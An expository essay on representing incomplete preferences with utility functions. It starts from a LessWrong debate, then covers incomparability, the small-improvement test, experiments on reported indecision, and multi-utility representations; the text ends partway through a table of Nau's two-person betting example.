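# Turning a partial preference order into a utility function: what is lost and what is added

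## The dispute and the terms it needs

In decision theory and economics, a preference is a comparison between two outcomes: an agent finds one better than the other, or finds them equally good. An agent's preferences need not cover every pair. Someone may prefer a week in Rome to a weekend there, and a new bicycle to an old one, but have no view on how a week in Rome compares with a new bicycle. A utility function, the standard mathematical representation of preferences, gives each outcome a number, with the preferred outcome getting the higher one. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a utility function compares every pair of outcomes. Anyone who writes one down for a person with gaps in her preferences therefore has to add the missing comparisons, and it matters where these come from and whether anyone can still identify them afterwards.

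Commenters on the discussion forum LessWrong argued about this under *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a post that was up by 29 September 2010. The post is about why people feel they ought to repay a rescuer when paying can bring them no further benefit, but the comments soon turned to whether people have utility functions at all. Two commenters, pjeby and Perplexed, did most of the arguing. pjeby held that people do not maximize anything, but act to keep the things they monitor, such as their own feelings, within tolerable limits. Perplexed defended the textbook theory, mainly as a standard for deciding well, and maintained that nobody can decide consistently without comparing the alternatives on a single scale.

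Another commenter gave a shorter argument for the same conclusion, that if you can say one decision is worse than another, you already have a criterion for sorting decisions into a line. As pjeby replied, this does not follow, because you may be able to compare some pairs but not others. For example, containment ranks {1, 2} above {1}, but it does not rank {1} against {2}, since neither contains the other.

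### Four claims

The participants often ran four claims together, and they are easier to judge apart.

The first argument, from pjeby, is that human preferences generally form only a partial order, so mapping them to a utility function necessarily loses information. The conclusion follows from the premise, because a list of numbers cannot mark a pair of options as unranked. The premise is empirical, though, and the thread contains little evidence for it. Elsewhere in the exchange, pjeby cited experiments in which people answer differently when the same problem is framed differently, eat more from larger dishes, or name a different price after seeing an unrelated number. Those findings show that preferences shift with circumstances, but not that they are incomplete, since a person could hold one complete ranking every morning and a different one every afternoon. Perplexed accepted the premise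 anyway, writing "True enough".

The second claim, also pjeby's, is that forcing a partial order into a single line ("linearizing" it) adds noise exactly where a person would have to stop and think. This is stronger than the first claim, which was only about what is missing. Noise here means rankings that have no basis in the person's preferences but look the same as those that do. It need not be random, since a program could return the same baseless ranking every time.

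Perplexed made the third claim, that the loss happens only "just in time". On this account, an agent stores how good each option's result would be in each state of the world, or way the facts may turn out. One option's result may be better than another's in some states and worse in others, so the stored values amount to a partial order. The agent gets a total order only by averaging each option's values, weighted by the probabilities of the states, and it waits until the moment of decision to do this.

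Perplexed and pjeby would both leave gaps in a preference order open until a choice requires filling them, but they disagree about how to fill them. When someone asked whether it would harm a person to settle her whole preference order in advance, pjeby answered that she would have to think consciously about many horrible comparisons, such as which of two tortures is worse, and that she has no reason to do so unless the choice comes up. Perplexed's agent computes an average from numbers it already has, while pjeby's person thinks about the choice and may form a preference that was not stored beforehand.

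A fourth claim came from a commenter who denied that anything literally disappears, since an agent's inputs are sensory and it can archive them. pjeby replied that the loss concerns human values, and that a utility function can avoid it only by including the whole human apparatus for thinking things over, which simplifies nothing. Both seem right, but about different information. An archive would let somebody rebuild the original preferences, gaps included. But an agent that consults only the finished utility function finds a definite ranking for every pair, so nothing prompts it to open the archive. The first commenter added that a machine had better not share human values, and should treat people and their goals as part of its environment. That moves the gaps from the machine's goals to its model of people, where somebody still has to represent them.

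### Rules that overlap

For the second claim, pjeby relied on an analogy from programming. In *predicate dispatch*, a program has several rules for one task, each with a condition. For each case, the program finds every rule whose condition the case meets and applies the most specific one. Condition P is more specific than condition Q if P logically implies Q, meaning that every case that meets P must also meet Q, and Q does not imply P.

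A shop has three rules. Members get 10% off, members who spend more than 100 euros get 15% off, and clearance goods carry no discount. A member who spends 150 euros on ordinary goods meets the conditions of the first two rules. The second condition implies the first, so she gets 15%. If a member buys a clearance coat marked at 40 euros, she meets the membership and clearance conditions, and neither implies the other. Implication orders the rules only partially, and it does not rank the two that apply to the coat.

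The programmer could put all the rules in a single order, such as their order in the file. Every case then gets an answer, and the member pays 36 euros. Had someone typed the clearance rule first, she would pay 40, and nothing in the shop's policy favours one order over the other. Alternatively, the program could report the conflict to a person, who finds out what the shop wants and writes a fourth rule, perhaps 5% off for members who buy clearance goods. The new condition implies both of the old ones, so the fourth rule takes precedence by the same logic as before. This is what pjeby meant by disambiguation. It differs from linearization because the fourth rule adds information that the first three did not contain. Linearization adds no information, which is why pjeby called it "injecting noise into the selection process".

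The conflict report is useful in itself. In the "business rules" systems that pjeby had built, an ambiguity meant either that a new kind of situation had come up or that somebody had forgotten to write down a rule, and a programmer who linearized the rules would learn of neither. According to pjeby, people similarly apply their most specific preference automatically and pass conflicts up to conscious thought, where they try to satisfy both preferences or strike a bargain between them. Even a bargain need not produce a common scale, because someone can swap a book for a lamp without putting a price on either.

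Perplexed asked how the programming example was relevant, having been talking about the choice an agent makes after it has analysed the results of each alternative. The objection is fair, because precedence among rules differs from preference among outcomes, and pjeby asserted that the two problems share a structure without showing it. The example does show, more narrowly, that gaps in a partial order can carry useful information and that an arbitrary convention can erase this information while the output still looks correct. It cannot show whether human preferences have such gaps.

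Later in the thread, pjeby challenged the other side to represent indecision in a utility function, as when someone looks for more information, searches for more options or wonders whether she has framed the problem badly. One reply was to assign high utility to those behaviours in the right conditions. A better one was to keep two numbers for each option, the expected utility and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the possible values spread around it). If two options have close expected values and wide spreads, the agent should gather information before it chooses. This answers the complaint that a maximizer cannot notice its own uncertainty, but it assumes that there is a definite value to estimate. If the shop has never decided what members should pay for clearance goods, research cannot narrow the estimate.

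### The vocabulary, on three outcomes

A small example will carry the definitions. A− is A made slightly worse, and each outcome has a value in two columns.

| Outcome | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| A− | 9 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 8 |

One outcome ranks above another if its value is higher in both columns, so A ranks above A−. B is unranked against either of them because its value is lower in column 1 and higher in column 2.

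A *partial order* is a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked, and the three outcomes under this rule form one. Transitive means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Preferences that form a partial order therefore cannot run in a circle. pjeby gave this answer when someone brought up the money pump, a series of trades that takes money from a person whose preferences do run in a circle.

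A *total order*, or complete order, compares every pair and may contain ties. Column 1 alone gives one (A, then A−, then B), and column 2 gives another (B, then A, then A−). The partial order consists of the comparisons on which the two agree. Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that in everyday cases people often neither have nor need complete preferences. Its example is a person choosing among five objects. If she knows that she prefers the first to each of the others, she can take it without ranking the remaining four. This is a reason not to require Perplexed's single axis for every decision, but it doesn't help someone choosing between A and B.

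The next two terms are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent prefers neither outcome. An agent is *indifferent* between two outcomes when each is at least as good as the other, as with two ten-euro notes. Any small improvement to one then decides the choice, so if one note comes with an extra cent, she takes that one. Two outcomes are *incomparable* when neither is at least as good as the other, and a small improvement to one may not decide the choice. A and B are an example. If they were equally good, then by transitivity B would be better than A−, because A is better than A−. But B is unranked against A−, so A and B are not equally good.

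A commenter in the LessWrong thread made a good point but blurred the distinction between incomparable options and equally good ones. The commenter wrote that economic theorists know all about partial orders, and gave Pareto optimality, demand theory and indifference curves as examples. Pareto's criterion does give a partial order, since it ranks one allocation above another only if somebody gains and nobody loses, and most pairs of allocations fail that test in both directions. But an indifference curve joins bundles of goods that a consumer finds equally good, and a total order can contain any number of such ties.

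A *completion* of a partial order is a total order that keeps all its rankings and ties and compares every remaining pair. A above A− above B is a completion of the example, and so is B above A above A−. Neither has ties, so both are *linear extensions*, the result of what pjeby called linearizing. An *added comparison* is a ranking that appears in the completion but not in the partial order, such as A− above B in the first completion.

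We can now state the first two claims in the thread more exactly. Suppose we assign 3 to A, 2 to A− and 1 to B. These numbers preserve the agent's one preference, for A over A−, but lose the record of which pairs she left open. Someone who sees only the numbers cannot tell that she ranked A over A− herself and that the numbering added the ranking of A− over B. The same step loses information and adds noise, but a person can mind one more than the other. Someone who never has to choose between A− and B may not care about the added comparison, but may still want to know that it was added.

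Utility numbers can be *ordinal* or *cardinal*. Ordinal utilities show only order, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. With cardinal utilities, the sizes of the differences are also meaningful. If column 1 is cardinal, the step from B up to A, which is 7, is seven times the step from A− up to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the distinction to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Earlier economists had treated utility as a quantity of pleasure, and Pareto argued that without an accurate way to measure it, social scientists should make only ordinal comparisons. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, then found ways to construct cardinal utilities from preferences, without measuring pleasure.

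The distinction is a problem for the "just in time" claim as Perplexed worded it. Perplexed's agent stores ordinal utilities for each state and averages them later. But if the numbers in column 2 are only ordinal, B's 8 could just as well be 800, which would greatly change any average that includes it. The agent therefore has to store cardinal utilities from the start, and these contain much more information than an order for each state.

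### What the columns stand for

The columns can be two states of the world. Let A be a picnic and B a visit to a museum, with dry weather in column 1 and rain in column 2. A− is the same picnic with a parking fee, which makes it a little worse in any weather. On this reading, the results of A and B depend on the facts, and the person has a definite preference in either state. She leaves A and B unranked because she does not know which state she is in. A weather forecast would help her rank them, and a perfect forecast would be enough to do so.

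The columns can also be two values that one person holds. Let A be a job that pays well but leaves little time for her family, and B a job that pays poorly but leaves plenty, with income in column 1 and family time in column 2. A− is the first job with slightly lower pay and slightly longer hours. She may know everything about both A and B and still rank neither above the other, so a better forecast would not help her. She has to work out how much income matters relative to family time, or look for a third job that gives her enough of both, and her preferences so far may not settle the question.

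Most of the misunderstanding on LessWrong comes from this. Perplexed described agents whose preferences are complete in every state and whose gaps come entirely from ignorance of the facts, so it was natural to fill those gaps with a probability for each state. The gaps pjeby had in mind come from considerations that conflict even when the facts are known, and nothing there corresponds to the probability of rain. The six numbers and the unranked pairs are the same in both cases, so a designer who receives only the table cannot tell whether the person whose preferences it records needs a forecast or more time to think.

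## Find out what each missing comparison means

Someone who says she prefers neither of two options may mean at least four different things, and each calls for a different next step.

She may be indifferent, as with the two ten-euro notes. The comparison then seems to be missing only if we record strict preferences but not ties. She can take either note without further thought.

A comparison may be missing because the person lacks facts. If one of two employers has not told her what the job pays, she cannot rank the offers until she finds out, which may take only a phone call.

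Her preference may depend on the state of the world, as with the picnic and the museum. If nobody can tell her on Thursday whether Saturday will be dry, she needs a probability of rain and some idea of how much better each option is in the weather that suits it. The distinction between this case and missing facts is practical and depends on whether anyone can find out the fact before she has to choose.

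Or her values may conflict, as with the two jobs. She then has to judge their relative importance, which nobody can look up for her.

Different kinds of gap are easy to confuse. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of someone who cannot decide between two insurance policies. She may be unsure how likely she is to fall ill or how much risk she is willing to bear. Health statistics would help her only in the first case.

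### The small-improvement test

Philosophers separate indifference from the other cases with a short test that goes back to a 1954 remark by the statistician Leonard Savage. The tester asks a person whether she prefers outcome A− (worth 9 and 1 in the two columns) or B (worth 3 and 8), and she says neither. The tester then improves A− slightly to A (worth 10 and 2), checks that she prefers A to A−, and asks her to compare A with B.

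Suppose she still prefers neither. If A− and B had been equally good, then by transitivity she would now prefer the improved option to the other. She doesn't, so they were not equally good. Since neither is better than the other, they are incomparable.

The argument also works with a slight worsening or a change that leaves the quality as it was, as van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) show in *Small amendment arguments*. In their example of unchanged quality, a music lover enjoys two Bob Dylan concerts equally. She prefers the second concert to a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, but has no preference between the first concert and the opera. If the first concert and the opera were equally good, the second concert and the opera would be too, but she prefers the second concert.

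A pair that passes the test may still be unranked for any of the other three reasons. A picnic and a museum visit pass it while the weather is uncertain, and so do two jobs whose pay and hours are fully known. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to ask the person which outing she would prefer if she knew it would rain, and which if she knew it would be dry. If she can answer both times and her answers differ, she needs a probability of rain to rank the outings. If she still cannot choose between two options when she knows all the facts, her values probably conflict.

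The test also assumes that her answers accurately describe her preferences. "I don't prefer A to B" may really mean "I can't tell whether I prefer A to B", which implies nothing about the preferences themselves. Someone who compares two heaps of sand by eye may be unable to say which is heavier, and adding a spoonful to one of them won't help, though a scale would still rank them by weight. Similarly, a person who has complete preferences but can't tell clearly what they are could give the same answers as a person whose preferences have gaps.

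Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument* that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from an indeterminacy that arises because "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as" are vague. It may be neither clearly true nor clearly false that A is better than B, just as a man can be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. A utility function that adds a comparison contradicts the person's preferences if all three comparisons are false. If they are only indeterminate, it makes her vague preferences precise, which seems a smaller fault.

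The proof also depends on transitivity. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) points out that the argument has no force unless we already have an independent reason to keep transitivity rather than completeness. Someone who is sure that preferences are complete can accept all three answers and conclude that the person's preferences are intransitive. On that reading, A is better than A−, and B is exactly as good as each.

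As van Hees and colleagues point out, a person with this ranking compares every pair and never has strict preferences that run in a circle. She can also choose a best option from the three, since she prefers none of them to A or B. But she may be open to exploitation. Starting with A, she would swap it for B and then swap B for A−, since each swap gives her something just as good. She would then pay a little to swap A− back for A.

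To rule this out, they use a condition weaker than transitivity, called Suzumura consistency. It forbids any chain in which each outcome is at least as good as the next and the last is strictly better than the first. The sequence A−, B, A is such a chain. Anyone who satisfies the condition and gives the three answers must therefore have a gap either between A− and B or between A and B, though the condition alone does not determine which. So the test proves less than its users often claim, because it leaves open whether the person has a gap or an intransitivity. Van Hees and colleagues add that the person with the complete ranking may be the one who has a problem choosing rationally, since a gap alone does not expose anyone to the circular trades.

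### Why forced choices hide gaps

When a person picks A over B in a forced choice, she may prefer A, be indifferent, or be unable to compare the two. Repeating the question does not show which is true. Six picks of A out of ten could come from a weak preference that she expresses unreliably, or from picking on impulse because she cannot compare the options.

Perfectly consistent choices don't show that a person can compare the options, either. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an earlier experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three accounts 50 times, at changing prices. Each account paid out in one of three states. One state had a probability of one third, and the subjects knew only that the other two shared the remaining two thirds. One subject spent about the same amount on every account in every round. His choices score 1.000 out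 of 1 for consistency and fit a standard logarithmic utility function almost perfectly. But he would have made the same choices if he had no idea how to compare the portfolios and split the money evenly to avoid the question.

Participants had no way to report that they could not rank two portfolios, but the experiment's design allows an indirect inference. Suppose someone buys portfolio X when she could have bought Y with money to spare, and in another round buys Y when she could have afforded X. A person who cannot rank X against Y might do both, but a person who prefers more money to less and always picks the best option from a complete ranking would not. If her choices instead form a longer cycle, from X to Y to Z and back to X, with no such conflict between any two portfolios, they fit a preference that is complete but intransitive. With only two accounts, every cycle would contain a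 conflict between two portfolios, so the experiment needed at least three accounts to separate incompleteness from intransitivity.

The inference assumes that people make no mistakes, but nearly everybody makes some. Only 20 of the 154 subjects were perfectly consistent. Most of the others came close. For at least 68 percent of subjects, Dembo and colleagues could remove every inconsistency by supposing that the person wasted less than a tenth of each budget. When two portfolio choices conflict, the cause may be a mistake or a missing comparison, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

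### Letting people say that they don't know

The obvious remedy is to let people say they don't know. Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 otherwise. For each pair, people could rank either gamble above the other, rank them "exactly the same", or say they did not know how they ranked them. Each person made 50 comparisons this way and another 50 in which they had to pick one gamble.

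To give people a reason to answer carefully, the experimenters told them that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and then choose for them between two gambles they had not seen. The algorithm would ignore every question they marked "I don't know". A person therefore gained by answering when she knew her preference and by marking "I don't know" when a guess would mislead the algorithm.

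In this experiment, 252 people, or 39 percent, said at least once that they did not know. They gave this answer 3.3 times in 50 on average, so it made up only 2 to 3 percent of all comparisons. A utility function would therefore misstate few of the comparisons, but at least one for many of the people.

They also seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie. When the two gambles were identical, 93 percent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 percent said that they didn't know. Reported gaps also involved gambles whose payoffs were further apart than those in reported ties. However, a tie needs an exact balance, so ties should be rarer than gaps, yet people reported ties in about 4.5 percent of comparisons. Some may have called two gambles "the same" when they could not rank them.

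The experiment also gives some evidence that missing probabilities did not cause most of the gaps. The 47 percent of subjects who were unsure of the probability that the word would be a verb were only somewhat more likely to report a gap than those who were sure (43 percent against 36 percent). When Nielsen and Rigotti repeated the experiment with about 300 new subjects and told them the exact probability, 37 percent still reported a gap. One of the original subjects was certain that the probability was 40 percent but still marked 14 pairs as unknown. Subjects with gaps seem not to have settled how much risk to accept for a chance of more money, which is a small conflict between values. Theorists often model such a conflict with several utility functions, ranking one gamble above another only if all of them agree.

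People say that they do not know which option they prefer much more often when an experimenter deliberately withholds facts. In a further treatment with 200 people, some payoffs were unknown amounts shown as symbols. Almost everybody could rank a gamble paying 14 dollars or x above one paying 8 dollars or x, because x drops out of the comparison. When one gamble paid 14 dollars or x and the other 14 dollars or y, 36 percent said that they did not know. About half said so when the payoffs were complicated sums, and 76 percent said so at least once in this treatment.

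Other experiments found very different percentages. Nielsen and Rigotti cite studies from the 1980s in which about 10 percent of subjects showed indecision, and a 2015 study in which 87 percent did. In the 1980s studies, the experimenter chose for anyone who did not know, while the 2015 study let people say they were unsure but still made them name a price. The share of people who ever report a gap depends heavily on how many questions they face and what happens when they admit to not knowing, so none of these percentages measures how common gaps are in general.

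Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou and Tejiščák (2022) ran an experiment in which, as Nielsen and Rigotti describe it, subjects chose among headsets. In one treatment they had to choose at once, and in the other they could pay a small cost to put off the decision until the end. When deferral was available, 35 percent used it, and choices were more consistent than under forced choice.

This is what we would expect if forced choices include arbitrary picks between options that people cannot rank. But Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that people may instead pay to wait because they like to keep their options open or expect to learn what they want by thinking about it. Costa-Gomes and co-authors themselves found some evidence of such learning. Halevy and colleagues also criticise Nielsen and Rigotti's algorithm because it doesn't guarantee that honest answers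 pay best and gives people no way to ask for a mixture of two gambles.

### Three reasons to toss a coin

Mixtures matter because people who cannot rank two options often leave the choice to chance. But people who are indifferent or want to hedge may do this too. Halevy and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the three motives. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students at the University of Toronto saw two shapes and bet on which had the larger area, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Everybody would rather bet on the larger shape, so any missing comparison comes from uncertainty about the areas, not from conflicting values.

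In one question, the student could bet on the left shape, bet on the right shape, or set the odds for a random draw between the two bets. In two more questions, she valued each bet separately by stating what chance of winning the same prize in a lottery would be worth as much as the bet. She could answer with a single number or a range. If the lottery's actual chance fell inside her range, a coin toss decided whether she got the lottery or the bet.

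An indifferent student answers 50 percent to both questions and does not care how she mixes. Hedging is harder to identify. An even mixture of the two bets wins half the time whichever shape is larger, and someone with complete preferences may value that protection against misjudging the shapes. But some sets of answers would be unreasonable even for a hedger.

Suppose a student gives a range of 45 to 55 percent for both bets. At the top of the range, she accepts a coin toss between the left bet and a 55 percent lottery when she could have had the lottery itself. She does the same with the right bet. If her preferences are complete, she must find each coin toss at least as good as the lottery. If she also likes hedging, she must find an even mixture of the two coin tosses at least as good too. Half the time this mixture gives her one of the two bets at random, which wins with probability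 50 percent, and half the time it gives her the 55 percent lottery. So she would have to find a 52.5 percent overall chance of the prize at least as good as a 55 percent chance, which is absurd. The natural assumption to give up is completeness. If she could not rank a coin toss against the lottery, accepting the coin toss does not show that she found it at least as good.

The students mixed the two bets in 63 percent of all rounds. Indifference explains 32 percent of these cases, and hedging could explain another 38 percent. The remaining 30 percent fit no complete preference of the very general kind that Halevy and colleagues considered. They call this share a lower bound, because someone with gaps in their preferences may also give answers that a hedger could give. Some of these choices could still be mistakes. But when the researchers left out three check rounds with an easy or obvious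 answer and kept only the students who had passed all three, the share fell to 26 percent, so confusion does not seem to account for most of it.

Although 73 percent of the students gave such answers at least once, only 19 percent did so in five or more rounds. In 53 percent of all rounds, the answers fitted ordinary expected utility. Whether a person has a gap evidently depends on which pair of options she is comparing.

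The missing comparisons in the shapes experiment come from missing facts, since measuring with a ruler would settle all of them, whereas those that Nielsen and Rigotti found came mainly from tastes. The results are compatible because the correct answers in the shapes experiment don't depend on taste.

### Gaps or random error

Many researchers have inferred gaps from inconsistent choices without offering any such extra answer. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, define a preference as an attraction that stays the same over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes of context. On that definition, somebody whose choice changes with the wording has no preference between the options. They consider the objection that people have complete preferences but their choices vary randomly, and they reply that the changes are systematic.

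In one study they cite, people considered two programmes for a polluted beach. One cleaned it completely for $750,000 a year and the other cleaned it partially for $250,000. Of those who chose directly, 48 percent took the complete clean-up. Others did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing value to make the two programmes equally good. Only 12 percent of them gave answers that favoured the complete clean-up.

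*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a difference can mislead because some tasks may be noisier than others. The paper's most basic model only requires somebody with one stable preference to favour the same option more than half the time in each task. If everybody prefers the partial clean-up, but slips are common in direct choice and rare in matching, the complete clean-up could get 48 percent in direct choice and 12 percent in matching, although nobody has a gap in her preferences or changes her mind.

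O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 747 experiments on risk. In 70 to 80 percent of them, people took the safer option more often when choosing than their stated valuations implied, and the usual interpretation is that their preferences were unstable. But even under strong assumptions about the noise, 80 to 90 percent of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

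The results were different when the researchers linked each person's choices to her own valuations. They could do this for 84 groupings of data and rejected stable preferences in roughly 80 percent of them. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half the groupings and less cautious in the other half. These rejections depend on the assumption that preferences and noise are normally distributed, and unstable preferences can still be complete. So the paper weakens the older argument for missing comparisons, which relied on group averages, but doesn't show that preferences are complete.

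The same caution applies to the most striking number in Nielsen and Rigotti. When people had stated a clear preference and later had to choose between the same two gambles, they reversed themselves 14 percent of the time. If every reversal indicates a gap, 98 percent of the subjects had incomplete preferences. But a person with complete preferences who slipped once in twenty answers would have about a 90 percent chance of reversing at least one of 45 answers. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that random choice could produce the reversals. They also found that people reversed themselves most on the pairs that others marked as unknown, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of gambles. This is some evidence that the reversals reflect gaps, but slips would also be most common where two gambles are close in value, and that closeness may also make them hard to rank.

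Forced choices also produced more violations of transitivity, at 4.0 percent, compared with 1.7 percent when people could say that they did not know or that the gambles were equal. Counting violations that involve reported ties raises the second figure to 3.3 percent. Again, gaps in people's preferences would explain the difference, but so would noise, because people who can avoid choosing in close cases will make fewer mistakes in the choices they do make.

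Better evidence comes from behaviour that a noisy but complete ranking would not produce. Someone with such a ranking may give a shaky number or pick the wrong shape, but she has no obvious reason to ask for a coin toss over a wide range of lotteries. In the experiment by Halevy and colleagues, the ranges averaged about 27 percentage points, and those for the two shapes often matched. If a student thinks the left shape has a 60 to 80 percent chance of being larger, she should give the right one 20 to 40 percent, so that the four numbers average 50. In rounds where students gave a range, that average fell between 49 and 51 percent about half the time. Random error is unlikely to produce this so often, but we would expect it from students who cannot narrow their beliefs to one probability.

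The same experiment included a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas. Students found the larger shape about equally often, 58 percent of the time with the squares and 55 percent with the rectangles, so the difficulty of seeing the difference does not by itself explain why their answers differed. They gave 50 percent for both bets half the time with the squares but only 18 percent of the time with the rectangles. They gave at least one range 32 percent of the time with the squares and 54 percent with the rectangles. Answers that fit no complete preference of the general kind rose from 19 percent with the squares to 28 percent with the rectangles. A student comparing two squares has to compare only one length, but with rectangles she has to weigh a difference in width against a difference in height, much as the person with two job offers has to weigh pay against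 family time.

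## Record the partial order without losing anything

Once we know which pairs a person leaves unranked, we need a way to record her preferences that keeps those gaps. For three outcomes, we could list her comparisons. We can't list them all when the options include lotteries, which give several outcomes with stated probabilities, because there are infinitely many lotteries. Economists and statisticians have therefore looked for numerical records from which we can recover the whole partial order.

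### One function keeps the rankings but not the gaps

Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but does not assume completeness. As Cailloux and Destercke summarise its condition on a utility function, u(x) must be greater than u(y) whenever the person prefers x to y, but it can also be greater when the person does not prefer x to y. For orders without lotteries, economists call such a function a Richter-Peleg utility, as in *Partial representations of orderings* (2024).

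Adding the two columns of the example gives a function of this kind, with 12 for A, 11 for B and 10 for A−. The sums preserve the person's one preference, for A over A−, but add rankings of A over B and of B over A−. Seven partial orders fit these sums, from one with no rankings to one that ranks all three outcomes, so nobody can recover the person's order from the sums alone.

The sums are still useful for making a choice. The option with the highest sum is always maximal, meaning that she prefers no other available option to it, because any option she preferred would have a higher sum. But B is maximal too, and anyone who follows the sums will never choose B when A is available.

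In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. He proposed repairing it either with a stronger continuity condition or by assuming that a finite number of linear functions define the preferences. The second repair already describes the person by several functions, which is how later authors made the numbers match the partial order exactly.

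### Several functions that must all agree

A utility set U represents a partial order if x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in U. The two columns form such a set because both rank A above A−, while one ranks B above both and the other ranks B below both. The set also distinguishes ties from gaps, since tied options have equal utility under every function in U, whereas a gap means that two functions in U rank the options in opposite orders.

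The rule uses "at least as good" because strict preference alone does not separate ties from gaps. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) starts from strict preference, so it needs an extra definition to recover the ties. It treats two lotteries as tied only if replacing one with the other, alone or in any mixture, never changes which comparisons are missing. The small-improvement test relies on the same idea.

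For a finite partial order without ties, we can always build a utility set from its linear extensions, because they all agree on exactly the comparisons in the original order. We often need only a few of them. The example has three linear extensions, but the two given by the columns are enough. Mathematicians call the smallest sufficient number the dimension of the order (Aryal 2025, *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*).

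Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a similar result for lotteries, where the functions in the set assign expected utilities (averages weighted by the probabilities). They kept the standard axioms apart from completeness:

- Preferences are transitive, and every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- If x is at least as good as y, this stays true when we mix each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportions, and if it is true of the mixtures, it is true of x and y. This is the independence axiom.
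- If two sequences of lotteries each approach a limit, and every lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the first limit is at least as good as the second. This is continuity.

The theorem covers any finite list of prizes and many infinite ones. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) provides similar theorems for arbitrary sets of prizes, as long as each lottery has finitely many prizes.

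If we treat both columns as cardinal utilities, we can apply the rule to A− and a lottery that gives A with probability 90 percent and B with probability 10 percent. In column 1, the lottery is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3, against 9 for A−. In column 2, it is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6, against 1. The lottery is worth more in both columns, so the person prefers it to A−, even though she cannot rank one of its prizes, B, against A−. If the chance of A were only 80 percent, the lottery would be worth 8.6 in column 1 and 3.2 in column 2, and she could not rank it against A− either.

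This result depends on how bad B is in column 1. She has not told us that if she has said only that she prefers A to A−. A utility set that records only that preference must contain every function with u(A) ≥ u(A−). Some of these functions give B a very low utility, so the lottery and A− stay unranked. A utility set can therefore add comparisons too, if whoever builds it leaves out functions that the person has not ruled out.

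Dubra and colleagues describe the set as unique "in a well defined sense", which allows different sets to represent the same preferences. We can multiply any function in the set by a positive number or add a constant to it without changing the preferences represented. We can also include the sum of the two columns, because a lottery that scores at least as high as another in both columns also has at least as high a sum. The preferences do determine the full collection of expected-utility functions that never contradict them. The number of functions in a set therefore has no psychological meaning, and a set of two does not show that the person has two competing values.

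Rescaling also shows that the single function's ranking is partly arbitrary. If we multiply column 2 by ten, the utility set gives the same rankings as before, but the sums become 30 for A, 83 for B and 19 for A−, so B moves to the top.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, state a condition that rules out such additions. In their setting, a planner combines the preferences of a group whose members each have a utility set. The usual Pareto condition requires that if every member finds x at least as good as y, the planner does too. Suppose every member's utility set consists of the two columns, and the planner adds the columns up. This satisfies the Pareto condition, but the planner now ranks A above B although nobody in the group does.

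Kurata and Nakamura add a second condition, that the planner must not find x at least as good as y if no member does. No member finds A at least as good as B, so the planner can no longer use the sums. If all the members have the same utility set, and its functions all rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way, the two conditions force the planner to adopt that set, apart from rescaling. Applied to a single person's preferences, the first condition forbids losing a ranking and the second forbids adding one.

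### When beliefs are undecided too

So far the probabilities have been known. When they aren't, a gap in the order can come from undecided beliefs or undecided tastes. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes the two. We represent undecided beliefs with one utility function and several probability distributions, and undecided tastes with one distribution and several utility functions. Either way, one option is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution or utility function in the set.

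Suppose the person choosing between the picnic and the museum thinks the chance of dry weather is between 40 and 60 percent. At 40 percent, the picnic is worth 5.2 and the museum 6. At 60 percent, they are worth 6.8 and 5, so she cannot rank them. At every probability in the range, though, she still prefers the picnic to the same picnic with a parking fee.

Ok and colleagues also found a partial form of completeness that, together with independence and continuity, characterizes the two models jointly. Preferences that lack this partial completeness need several distributions and several utility functions at once. Seidenfeld and colleagues represent such preferences by a set of pairs, each with one distribution and one utility function, and it matters which distribution goes with which function.

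*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) discusses an example with two states and three prizes, where the worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Suppose Clara gives the first state a probability of 10 percent and the middle prize a utility of 0.1, while David's numbers are 30 percent and 0.4. We want to record only the preferences they share. An obvious compromise would be to average their numbers, which gives 20 percent and 0.25.

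We now offer them two bets, each of which begins with a coin toss. In the first bet, heads gives the middle prize if the first state occurs, and tails gives a 5 percent chance of the best prize. In the second, heads gives a 55 percent chance of the best prize if the first state occurs, and tails gives the worst prize. In every other case they get the worst prize.

| Probability and utility | First bet | Second bet |
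|---|---|---|
| Clara (10%, 0.1) | 0.030 | 0.0275 |
| David (30%, 0.4) | 0.085 | 0.0825 |
| Averages (20%, 0.25) | 0.050 | 0.0550 |
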